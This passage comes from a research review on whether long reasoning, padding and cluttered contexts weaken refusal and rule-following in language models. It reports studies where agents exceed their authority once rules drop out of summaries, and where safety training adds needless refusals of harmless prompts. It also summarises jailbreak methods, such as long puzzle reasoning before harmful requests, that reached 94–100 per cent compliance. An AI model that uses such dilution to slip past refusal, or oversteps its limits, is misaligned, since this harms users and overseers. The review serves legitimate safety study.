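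In the main experiment, models reasoned about a harmless puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before they responded to the harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 94 to 100 per cent of 100 requests. The best of three earlier methods reached 22 to 69 per cent, depending on the model. The result for o4-mini (94 per cent) fits least well with the earlier optimism, because OpenAI had used deliberative alignment to make the model reason about its safety policies.

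Zhao and colleagues optimised their prompts to defeat refusal, so these rates don't estimate the effect of an ordinary puzzle. They compared the prompts with other attacks, but not with the same requests after a short puzzle or an equally long stretch of easy work. Without those controls, length, difficulty, an unfamiliar kind of prompt and a tendency to continue an unfinished task could each explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also judged whether the answers were harmful. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* that, under high load, refusal fell from 21.5 to 4.0 per cent in one DeepSeek model and from 29.2 to 0.6 per cent in a larger one. They give the same low figures for load combined with two other manipulations, so load alone may have had a smaller effect.

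Users can set GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, which allowed a partial check on the role of reasoning. Zhao and his co-authors tested the model on 50 requests, and it complied with 72 per cent at minimal effort, 76 per cent at low effort and 68 per cent at high effort. Compliance should have risen with effort if long reasoning weakened refusal by itself, and fallen if OpenAI's expectation held here, but it showed no steady trend. With only 50 requests per setting, though, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points would probably have gone undetected. The researchers also point out that the setting is an imperfect measure of reasoning length, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it affects the chain of thought.

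This is a poor match for a memory load because Baddeley and Hitch's students held digits in memory while they reasoned, whereas these models worked on the puzzle before turning to the request. The closer human comparison is ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited reserve, though large replications could hardly detect the effect. A model has no such reserve. Its weights don't change during the puzzle, so any later effect has to come from the text the puzzle leaves in its context.

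### The refusal signal in Qwen3-14B

To find out what that text does, Zhao and his co-authors looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They computed a refusal direction in the way that Arditi and colleagues had introduced, and checked it on ordinary requests without a puzzle. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 per cent, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94 to 1 per cent. They then defined the refusal component, R, as the amount of the direction present at the last token of the text so far:

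R = h · v

Here h is the list of activations at that token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of one.

The researchers took a 47,000-token chain of thought about a puzzle and cut tokens from its middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. As the chain got longer, the refusal component fell for harmful requests, most clearly in the late layers, but changed little for harmless ones. Because the cuts came from the middle, every version ended in the same words, so a difference in the final words can't explain the fall. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but weaker pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

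The problem is that each version stopped at the end of the puzzle reasoning, so they took the reading before the model had begun to consider the request. Ri and colleagues measured how well activations separate chains of thought that end in refusal from those that end in compliance. In all nine models they examined, the separation was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the chain and recovered as the reasoning finished. A weak signal partway through a chain therefore seems normal and need not mean that the model will comply.

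*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) gives another reason to look at the end of the chain. In several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, the refusal signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens. Those models were reasoning about the harmful request, so the signal may not drop the same way after a puzzle. A sudden drop at the end is a different mechanism from gradual weakening as the reasoning gets longer, and measurements that stop at the end of the puzzle can't show which one led to the harmful answers.

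The refusal direction may also not capture everything that keeps a reasoning model refusing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output away from refusal. This reversed 39 per cent of refusals when they left the existing chain of thought in place and 70 per cent when they removed it, so the written reasoning was helping to sustain the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain under the same push, 94 per cent of refusals reversed, and the new chain preserved about half of that effect after the push ended.

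This suggests a simpler explanation of the puzzle result. A chain of thought about a harmful request usually contains reasons to refuse it, which make refusal more likely, while a chain of thought about a puzzle contains no such reasons. The model could therefore fail to refuse because it wrote little about the request, regardless of the puzzle's length. One could test this by keeping the puzzle the same and having the model assess the request before it answers. If refusals returned with the puzzle still in the context, neither its length nor its difficulty would be enough to explain the failures.

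Joad and colleagues found that models have several distinct refusal directions, so a fall along one doesn't show what happened along the others. It also doesn't show that the model stopped recognising harm, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure separately.

### Attention to the harmful words

Zhao and his co-authors call their explanation refusal dilution. They propose that harmful words in the context strengthen the refusal direction and harmless words weaken it, so a long puzzle leaves the harmful words with too small a part of the model's attention to trigger a refusal. To test this, they compared the attention going to two passages of the prompt whose wording stayed the same throughout:

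attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle's instructions

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about 17 per cent. It fell most in layers 15 to 35, which overlap the layers where the refusal component was strongest.

However, diluting attention with extra text would not change this ratio. In the softmax formula, extra text increases the total, which shrinks the shares of both passages by the same factor. Suppose that the request gets 1.9 per cent of a head's attention and the puzzle's instructions get 10 per cent. If further reasoning makes the total four times as large, the shares fall to about 0.5 and 2.5 per cent, and the ratio is still 0.19. For the ratio to fall to 0.158, the model must have changed how it scored the two passages, in favour of the puzzle. This shift of attention towards the current task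 could well weaken refusal, but 4,000 tokens of some other text might not produce it.

The attention measurement also covers a much narrower range than the one for the refusal component, which went up to 47,000 tokens. It records attention from the last token of the response, after the model has answered. For ten cases, the researchers mapped attention at the start of the harmful answer, which is a better moment, and most of it went to the puzzle reasoning. But they had no refused requests to compare these with. The puzzle reasoning made up most of the context, so it might receive most of the attention when a model refuses too.

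Next, they switched off individual attention heads. From layers 15 to 35, they selected the 60 heads whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. In the comparisons they show, switching off six of the selected heads weakened the refusal component more than switching off six random heads did. Among the selected heads, six from layers 15 to 23 mattered more than six from the deeper layers. This is good evidence that some of these heads help produce the refusal signal.

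The ablation result is weaker evidence that long reasoning reduces refusal through these heads. Many random heads may not attend to the request at all, so switching them off would do little whether or not the dilution explanation is correct. A stricter control would use heads that attend to the request just as much but whose attention to it does not fall as the reasoning grows. A more direct test would restore the selected heads' attention to the request after a long puzzle and check whether refusals return. The ablations also measured only the refusal component, not how often the model refused.

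### Later tests and newer models

No direct replication of the puzzle experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. In a close successor to the pilot, Ri and colleagues controlled how long four open models reasoned about 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. They shortened chains of thought by cutting them off partway, and lengthened them without changing the wording of the prompt by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning.

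In three of the four models, reasoning closer to the natural length tended to raise compliance, as it had in s1-32B. Compliance rose for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so much of the change was probably in general willingness to answer. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more of both. Forcing any of the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point changed little. This makes it more likely that the wording of the pilot's extended condition, and not the length of the reasoning, raised compliance from 51 to 80 per cent. However, s1-32B was not one of the four models and may behave differently.

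Ri and her co-authors tested a published defence that opens the chain of thought with a five-word reminder to think about safety. The reminder had a larger effect than any amount of forced reasoning. The table gives refusal rates without and with the reminder, and the resulting refusal gaps.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% → 32% | 6% → 14% | 7 → 18 points |
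| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29% → 69% | 21% → 49% | 8 → 20 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 53% → 68% | 39% → 72% | 14 → −4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 78% | 45% → 49% | 29 → 29 points |

Ri and her co-authors conclude that such defences mostly trade harmful answers for needless refusals. That describes Phi-4-Reasoning well, since it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones when given the reminder. But in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests more than doubled, so the reminder seems to have helped them tell the two apart. The content of a chain of thought appears to affect refusal more than its length does. The gaps are small partly because the researchers chose difficult requests of both kinds. On one standard set of plainly harmful requests, all four models complied less than 12 per cent of the time.

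These results also count against the idea that a puzzle works by using up effort that the model needs for deliberation. Only 15 to 34 per cent of the chains that Ri and her co-authors analysed switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and 71 to 92 per cent of the switches had no significant effect on the answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found something similar in frontier models. Their reasoning rarely turned harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. If models seldom change course while thinking about a request, there is little deliberation for a puzzle to displace. Borderline requests may be an exception, since some reasoning models seem to settle those in the chain of thought.

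Newer commercial models show no sign of the pilot's pattern when they reason normally. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and their refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In s1-32B, moving from minimal to natural reasoning had changed compliance by 24 points. Small average changes can hide larger ones in opposite directions, but they make it unlikely that reasoning is harmful in general.

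Unrelated text doesn't always weaken refusal. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added random, irrelevant material to harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rates rose by 28.6 and 13.3 per cent on two test sets. Its refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same or fell, so the model had not become more cautious overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models that had complied almost every time after a long puzzle. Irrelevant text alone is therefore unlikely to fully explain that compliance, though a model may treat material it is given differently from thousands of tokens it has written itself.

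Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and several developers began to evaluate fixes. Later models generally resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that no family of automated attacks succeeded on more than 8.8 per cent of harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This figure is not comparable with the 94 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, because the 2026 study counted a success only if at least four of five judging models confirmed it, and its strongest attacks searched for effective wording instead of relying on long unrelated reasoning.

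## Refusal in long and cluttered contexts, 2025–2026

A long puzzle gives a model more text, harder work and thousands of tokens of its own writing all at once. To isolate the effect of the amount of text, researchers can leave a harmful request unchanged and surround it with material the model doesn't have to work on. If extra text dilutes attention to the request, refusals should become less common as the context grows. In the most direct test so far, refusals became less common in one model and more common in another.

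### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They used 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm test set, in categories such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks. The tools were simulated, so no post or email reached anyone. Each task came with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that a failure would reflect the padding rather than difficulty with planning.

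The researchers then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, about as much text as a long novel. They placed it before or after the task, and it consisted of random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles on the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for increasing amounts of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
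|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rises from about 5% to 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Falls from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dips slightly, then jumps near the model's length limit | Falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stays very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |

The two figures for Grok's final refusal rate come from an inconsistency in the paper. Hadeliya and colleagues give about 10 per cent in the abstract, but write in the results that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40 per cent. Refusals fell substantially in either case.

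Grok refused less often in longer contexts, but it did not complete more harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most 5 per cent of its official limit of 2 million. By 200,000 tokens it could not complete even the harmless tasks.

Conversely, some of GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may have been breakdowns. A model that has lost track of its task might apologise and stop, which looks like a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they counted. GPT-4.1-nano also judged which responses were refusals for every model except GPT-5. Its decisions nearly matched those of the larger GPT-4o on a sample, but muddled answers after 200,000 random tokens may be harder to classify. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than it had with 200,000 and scored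 about the same on harmful tasks as on harmless ones.

A small share of refusals came after the agent had started using its tools. Longer contexts increased this share, especially in Grok. The model may have detected the harm late, or it may have stopped because it had difficulty with the task. Either way, a refusal after several steps can come too late to prevent some of the harm.

GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks also depended on the kind of padding. They were highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and finally other tasks. When the padding was other tasks, the model had to pick out the right instruction and, as the prompt specified, ignore the rest, but it did not have to solve or remember any of them. They were therefore more like the words that Tinghög's subjects had to avoid looking at during the film than the digits they had to hold in memory.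 Some of these other tasks were also harmful and could have prompted refusals by themselves. The comparison can't show whether they did, because the score falls both when a model refuses a harmful task and when it fails at one.

Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. In the simple softmax formula, only the number of other tokens and their scores matter, so the position of the padding should make no difference. Distance explains the result better, because padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the model starts to act. Distance also mattered in Du and colleagues' experiments. In ordinary use, an agent's history mostly comes before the latest request, so the results in the table may exaggerate the problem.

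Shortening the context can reduce refusals as well. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested a technique in which a separate network, called an encoder, turns a prompt into a more compact form before the model processes it. One version of the Mistral model refused 62.8 per cent of harmful prompts in their original form and 10.9 per cent after compression, while its refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero. Dilution can't easily explain the drop, because less text should mean less dilution. The compressed form may have lost information about the harm, or it may have been unlike anything in the model's safety training.

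### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A long context can also hide a user's intent. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, each presented in four forms. In one form, a passage stated the aim outright. In the others, the model had to infer it from two, three or four incomplete passages. All four forms ended with a neutral question. The researchers presented the passages either alone or scattered through books, in contexts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

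They measured safety as the share of answers that did not fully carry out the harmful aim. Confused or incomplete answers also count as safe, so this share is not a refusal rate. The table gives the averages over all 15 models.

| How the text conveys the aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage states it | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two passages to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
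| Three passages to follow in order | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four passages with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The top row is the cleaner test of length, and there adding text had little effect. Fourteen of the 15 models stayed at 91 per cent or above even with 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55. Having to infer the aim lowered safety by 40 to 48 points before the researchers added any text. Bringing the total to 16,000 tokens lowered it by about 12 more points, but going from 16,000 to 64,000 lowered it by only about one more. If attention dilution were the main cause, safety should have kept falling as the text grew.

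The models could usually infer the aim from separate passages. Fu and colleagues built harmless versions of the same problems, and GPT-OSS-20B worked out the aim from four passages every time at all three lengths, while its safety on the harmful versions fell from 86 to 40 per cent. A general shortage of capacity should have hurt performance on both versions. But the harmless problems may have been too easy to reveal a small loss, since the model could have become somewhat worse and still solved them all.

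GPT-OSS-120B was safer when it reasoned more. At 64,000 tokens, it gave safe responses 12 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at high. To find out why, the researchers read the chains of thought of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 73 per cent of its responses were unsafe because it combined the passages without recognising the aim as harmful. At high effort, this fell to 13 per cent. The share of responses in which it gave a warning but still complied fell less, from 20 to 10 per cent.

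Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the aim and recognising its harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget. This would resemble cognitive load, with inferring the aim as the secondary task. A simpler possibility is that a longer chain of thought is more likely to spell out the aim, and these models nearly always avoid carrying out an aim that the text states. Researchers could test this by having the model write down the aim in one sentence before it answers, with no further reasoning. If safety returned to nearly 100 per cent, the models must have had enough capacity to judge the aim.

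Extra safety training also improved safety, but it led to many more refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained further for safety. On aims that the model had to infer, average safety rose from 34.2 per cent to 82.3 per cent with the SafePath method and to 55.0 per cent with STAR-1. Over-refusal, measured on harmless prompts from a standard test set, rose from 1.6 per cent to 41.2 and 36.4 per cent respectively. With STAR-1, safety therefore rose by about 21 points and over-refusal by about 35. Much of the improvement in safety may have come from more refusals of all kinds of prompts, although the two measures use different prompts and so cannot be used to calculate a refusal gap.

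The untrained version was safest on the hardest problems, scoring 47.5 per cent with four passages and 29.0 per cent with two, probably because the small model often failed to work out what the four passages meant. Researchers who count every failure to do harm as safety will therefore mistake some failures of comprehension for caution.

### Moral dilemmas shown as pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied visual clutter in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, giving moral dilemmas to six models that accept images as well as text. In text mode, the model read a short description of the dilemma. In image mode, it saw a scene in the style of a video game, with the description written into the picture. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the writing, then judged the dilemma from that description and the copied text. Comparing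 text with captions measures the effect of extra detail, and comparing captions with images measures the effect of the visual format. All six models could copy the writing with more than 95 per cent similarity, so misreading is unlikely to explain the results.

One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. In text mode, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 per cent at the best. For most models, the ratio had much the same effect in caption mode as in text mode, even though the captions averaged about 450 tokens. In image mode, Llama's rate stayed between 30 and 35 per cent whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6, which had little safety training, acted about 10 per cent of the time in text mode but nearly always in image mode, even when this would kill more people than it saved.

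Captions had some effect on other judgments. In text mode, Llama's log odds of acting were 0.42 lower if the plan used somebody's death as the means of saving others. The reduction shrank to 0.24 with captions, and with images it became a slight increase of 0.06.

Yang and colleagues use dual-process theory to interpret these results, suggesting that images activate intuition-like processing that overrides deliberation. However, they asked for only a yes or a no in all three modes, so most of these models wrote no reasoning that an image could interrupt. Under Greene's theory, disrupted deliberation should also lead to more rejection of harm, but LLaVA accepted nearly all of it. Llama's answers moved towards the middle from both ends, much as Quinlan and Cohen would expect if people had begun to guess.

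Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer the dilemmas in text and caption mode but almost never did in image mode. Yet it weighed the numbers more consistently across the three modes than most of the other models, so whatever removed its refusals had little effect on that weighing. One cause that Yang and colleagues propose is that developers do most safety training on text. This explanation, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, does not require a shortage of capacity. Qwen3-VL was more consistent with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion, which fits a capacity explanation better, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

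### Losing safety instructions over a long session

Users often give an agent safety rules, such as to get approval before deleting any email. Obeying such a rule is different from refusal, because the task is legitimate and the model hasn't been trained on that specific rule. But these rules can test whether a model still acts on an instruction it read much earlier.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios in which a user sets a rule, talks about other things and later returns to the task. They varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. After a short conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule 1.0 per cent of the time, with or without a reminder. After a long one, the rate was still 1.0 per cent with a reminder, but it was 12.4 per cent when the model had to rely on the user's earlier statement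 of the rule.

The long conversations came to only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what GPT-5.5 can accept. All six other models also broke the rule more often after a long conversation when they got no reminder. Even with the reminder, though, Llama 3.1 8B's breach rate rose from zero in short conversations to 17.5 per cent in long ones. Dilution may explain the general pattern, since a reminder puts the rule back next to the task. Alternatively, a model may assume that a rule from many turns ago applied only to a job that is now finished, whereas Shen and colleagues counted every rule as valid until the user withdrew it.

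*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reported that models stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In a long debugging session, Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Of the other bans, only the one on code blocks declined similarly, to 53 per cent at turn 25. The model still followed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" at least 87 per cent of the time at that point. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke any of the rules.

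Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but a matched-length control in two other models suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length. Adding descriptions of cloud-computing tools made the models break more rules. Slightly longer neutral descriptions accounted for 38 per cent of this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Dilution could still play a part if the cloud tools attracted more attention because they resembled the task. The model's own output may also be a cause, because each incident number or forbidden bullet point it writes is an example to copy. The rules were arbitrary formatting rules, and a ban that safety training reinforces may last longer.

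Agents can also lose a rule completely. When a session outgrows the context window, the software around the model usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction, which can delete the rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from a rule that remains in the text but loses influence. Deletion is much closer to a person forgetting the digits, because the model can no longer look back at the words.

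*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deleting rules from an agent's context, using five models doing ordinary office and technical work, such as undoing a faulty software release. In four kinds of task, no agent exceeded its authority when it had the full history or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary left the rules out, agents exceeded their authority in 87 per cent of runs. Ying and colleagues chose these tasks because they had produced many violations before, and over ten kinds of task the figure was 62 per cent. Urgency had a much smaller effect. Among agents that had lost the rules and had the chance to break them, a pressing deadline or similar demand raised violations from 49 to 61 per cent.

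An agent can hardly be expected to respect a limit it never sees, so the 87 per cent does not reveal a weakness in the model's judgment. The figure also does not estimate how often real compaction fails, because the researchers themselves left the limits out of the summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that earlier work had found that users' constraints often do not survive compaction. The zero for summaries that kept the rules is more informative for a theory of load, since it means that shortening the history did not by itself make the agents less careful.

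### Why refusals rise in one model and fall in another

Fu and colleagues' averages obscure opposite changes in the safety of individual models, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. The table shows the safety of four of the models they tested when the harmful aim was spread over four passages.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 48% | 37% |
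| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 29% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 30% | 36% |

A general loss of capacity would make models worse at whatever takes effort, but it would not by itself explain why added text makes one model safer and another less safe. If models also fall back on different defaults when overloaded, Grok's would have to be compliance and GPT-4.1-nano's refusal, the opposite of their usual behaviour. Without padding, Grok refused about 80 per cent of harmful tasks and GPT-4.1-nano about 5 per cent.

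A more natural explanation for some of these results is that the models lose track of the request. If a model's response depends less and less on what the user asked, very high and very low refusal rates will both tend to move towards the middle. The inconsistency over Grok's final rate therefore matters. A rate of 40 per cent would put Grok level with GPT-4.1-nano, as this explanation would allow, whereas 10 per cent would mean that the two models' order had reversed. The safety scores of Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash may likewise have risen because the models could no longer piece together the harmful aim. Fu and colleagues ran their harmless control on three other models.

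Differences in training could also produce opposite shifts in refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues think the models' safety mechanisms may differ, and long tasks may be unlike the short ones the models were trained on. Safety training that covers only short prompts doesn't determine how a model will respond to a long one, so refusals could rise or fall. This would also fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused more harmful requests when *Lost in the Noise* surrounded them with random text. But this explanation would fit any result, so it needs a separate test, such as training one model on long harmful and harmless requests and checking whether padding still changes its refusals.

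None of these experiments required a model to complete a second task correctly, so they don't show whether refusal competes with other tasks for a shared capacity.

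## Whether two tasks compete for a shared capacity in language models, 2024–2026

Holding digits in memory slows people's reasoning, apparently because both tasks draw on working memory. For a puzzle to weaken refusal in the same way, a language model would need to use the same limited resource for solving the puzzle and for refusing. No study has clearly identified such a resource. Researchers have looked for one by giving models a memory test from psychology, puzzles with adjustable length and difficulty, and, in 2026, two tasks at once, scoring both.

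### Fixed computation per token

Every token passes through the same number of layers, so a longer prompt brings more computation. A model with 32 layers performs 3,200 steps of computation on a 100-token request, one for each token in each layer. A 400-token puzzle adds 12,800 steps without reducing the number for the request. If the request comes first, its activations are the same whether or not a puzzle follows, because tokens can't attend to later ones. In contrast, the effort people put into the digits is no longer available for the dilemma.

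Storage isn't obviously scarce either. *When Context Changes* (2026), a study of how models keep track of facts that change, notes that the old and new statements both stay visible and calls this a critical divergence from human memory. A six-digit load would have had little effect on Baddeley and Hitch's students if they had been free to write the digits down, and a reasoning model can do the equivalent by writing intermediate results in its chain of thought and reading them back later.

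The model can do only a limited amount of work at each token, though, because it has a fixed number of layers. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) describes earlier work by Biran and colleagues on questions such as who was married to the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. Early layers complete the first step, but the remaining layers often fail to complete the second. If the model wrote "John Lennon" first, it could use all its layers again for the second step. Two tasks might therefore compete if the model has to make progress on both at the same token. This could happen at the start of a reply, where safety training seems to have much of its effect.

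Tasks can also interfere with each other without using up a shared capacity. A side task might draw attention away from a request, or its content might get mixed up with the request's content inside the model. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) found that models can carry out several distinct tasks at the same time, apparently by mixing their internal representations of those tasks. Finally, a model's output has a maximum length, and a long solution to a puzzle could reach it before the model gets to the request.

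### The n-back test

In the n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, the second K is a match when n is 2. The person has to remember the last n letters and update them as each new one appears, and most people do much worse once n reaches 3.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 the n-back test. They measured d′, which shows how well the answers separate matches from non-matches, and defined the model's capacity as the n at which d′ dropped to about 1. GPT-3.5's capacity was about 3, similar to that of people, and they suggested that human and model memory might work alike in some respects. But they chose the threshold of 1 themselves, and GPT-4 did so much better that they never reached its limit.

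Hu and Lewis objected that a model with a poor score may be doing a different task. On 2-back trials, Qwen 1.5 14B consistently compared each letter with the one just before it, which is the 1-back task. An experimenter would conclude that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions. Gemma 2 27B began with the right task and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. The drift got worse when Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in the record of its earlier replies, so the model was probably copying its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B had little trouble with 3-back. At 10-back it retrieved the right letter 57 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent after worked examples of all the easier versions. Because examples make the prompt longer, they should not have helped if the problem were a full memory.

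This objection doesn't explain the whole decline. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models and checked which version of the task best fitted their answers. The correct version nearly always fitted best, but the median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At 2-back, the models wrongly accepted 79 per cent of lures one place off and only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

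Gong, who had also led the 2023 study, compared two explanations. Attention might be too blurred to pick out the right position, or it might find the right position while the content of other letters corrupts the answer. When the models missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task had attended to the wrong position in at most 16 per cent of cases. Sharpening the attention of the top heads raised d′ by only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60. With that information removed, Qwen2.5 14B did better at 3-back than the unmodified model had done at 2-back. The intervention tests the explanation but does not fix the problem, because the researcher must already know the right position.

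A simple classifier could also tell true matches from lures almost perfectly using the models' activations, although the models' answers barely separated them. The information was present but had little influence on the output, which is also what researchers suspect happens when a model represents a request as harmful and complies anyway. Gong's evidence comes from one narrow task and from models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the same fault affects refusal.

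*Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models got worse at reporting the current value of an item the more often the text had updated it, even when the input length was fixed. The paper attributes this to a limited capacity resembling working memory. Interference between similar items, in this case the old values and the new one, could explain it just as well without any general capacity being exhausted. If so, a side task might impair performance more by resembling the request than by being difficult.

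### Two benchmarks that vary the load

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) introduced ICE, a benchmark that varies the amount and position of irrelevant text around multi-step questions and includes a control with neutral filler of the same length. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly without extra text, 82 per cent with neutral filler, and 72 per cent when passages from unrelated documents made up most of the added load. Accuracy fell less, to 78 per cent, when all the irrelevant passages came before the question's own material. The kind of text therefore seems to have mattered more than its length.

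That conclusion rests on one model, Gemini. Three of the other four scored zero in every condition, including the one with no extra text, and GPT-4o often left out its final answer. The data also do not fully support Adapala's theory that each model has a fixed working-memory capacity and that accuracy drops sharply once relevant and irrelevant text together exceed it. Gemini's accuracy instead declined gradually, from 82 to 78 to 72 per cent, as the load rose from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent. A sharp drop could look gradual if questions of different lengths reached the limit at different loads, but Adapala did not estimate the capacity independently.

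*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) separated the factors more cleanly. Its logic puzzles describe several people and then change their attributes step by step, with statements such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." At the end, the model has to report one attribute of one person. The researchers varied three things independently: the number of people and attributes, the number of statements, and the share of statements that change that person's attributes.

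The number of statements had the largest effect, and all 22 reasoning models got worse as it increased. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with 20 statements to 76 per cent with 250, and o3 was the only other model to stay above 50 per cent. But each extra statement also adds a step, because the model has to check whether the statement applies. The benchmark therefore separates length from the complexity of each step, but not from the total amount of work.

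Most models did worst when about a quarter to a half of the statements were relevant. If distractors simply used up capacity, accuracy should have been lowest when nearly all the statements were distractors. Perhaps models have little to keep track of when few statements are relevant and little to filter out when few are distractors, but have to do a lot of both when the mix is more even.

Some failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and the response together. When puzzles had 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded this limit on 280 of 350 puzzles and GPT-5 on 32. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might mistake these failures for mental overload. Kaiser and colleagues caution that "cognitive load" in a model refers to computational constraints, not to a biological working memory.

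Neither benchmark includes a second task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) comes closer, because it combined test questions with an instruction about how to format the answer. The combination made models follow the instruction less reliably and answer the questions less accurately. DeepSeek's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.8 to 68.4 per cent. The largest reported drop, from 93 to 27 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini on mathematical problems, is less informative because the first figure is for single problems and the second is for chains of three with the formatting instruction. The paper attributes the drop to reasoning used on the format, but even without the instruction, a model that gets each problem right 93 per cent of the time would get three in a row right only about 80 per cent of the time.

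### Arithmetic in the middle of a sentence

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, April 2026) tested whether a second task changes how models interpret sentences. People under load rely more on plausibility and less on grammar, so they are more likely to misread "the cocktail blended the bartender" as "the bartender blended the cocktail". Load has a similar effect on how people judge arguments with believable conclusions.

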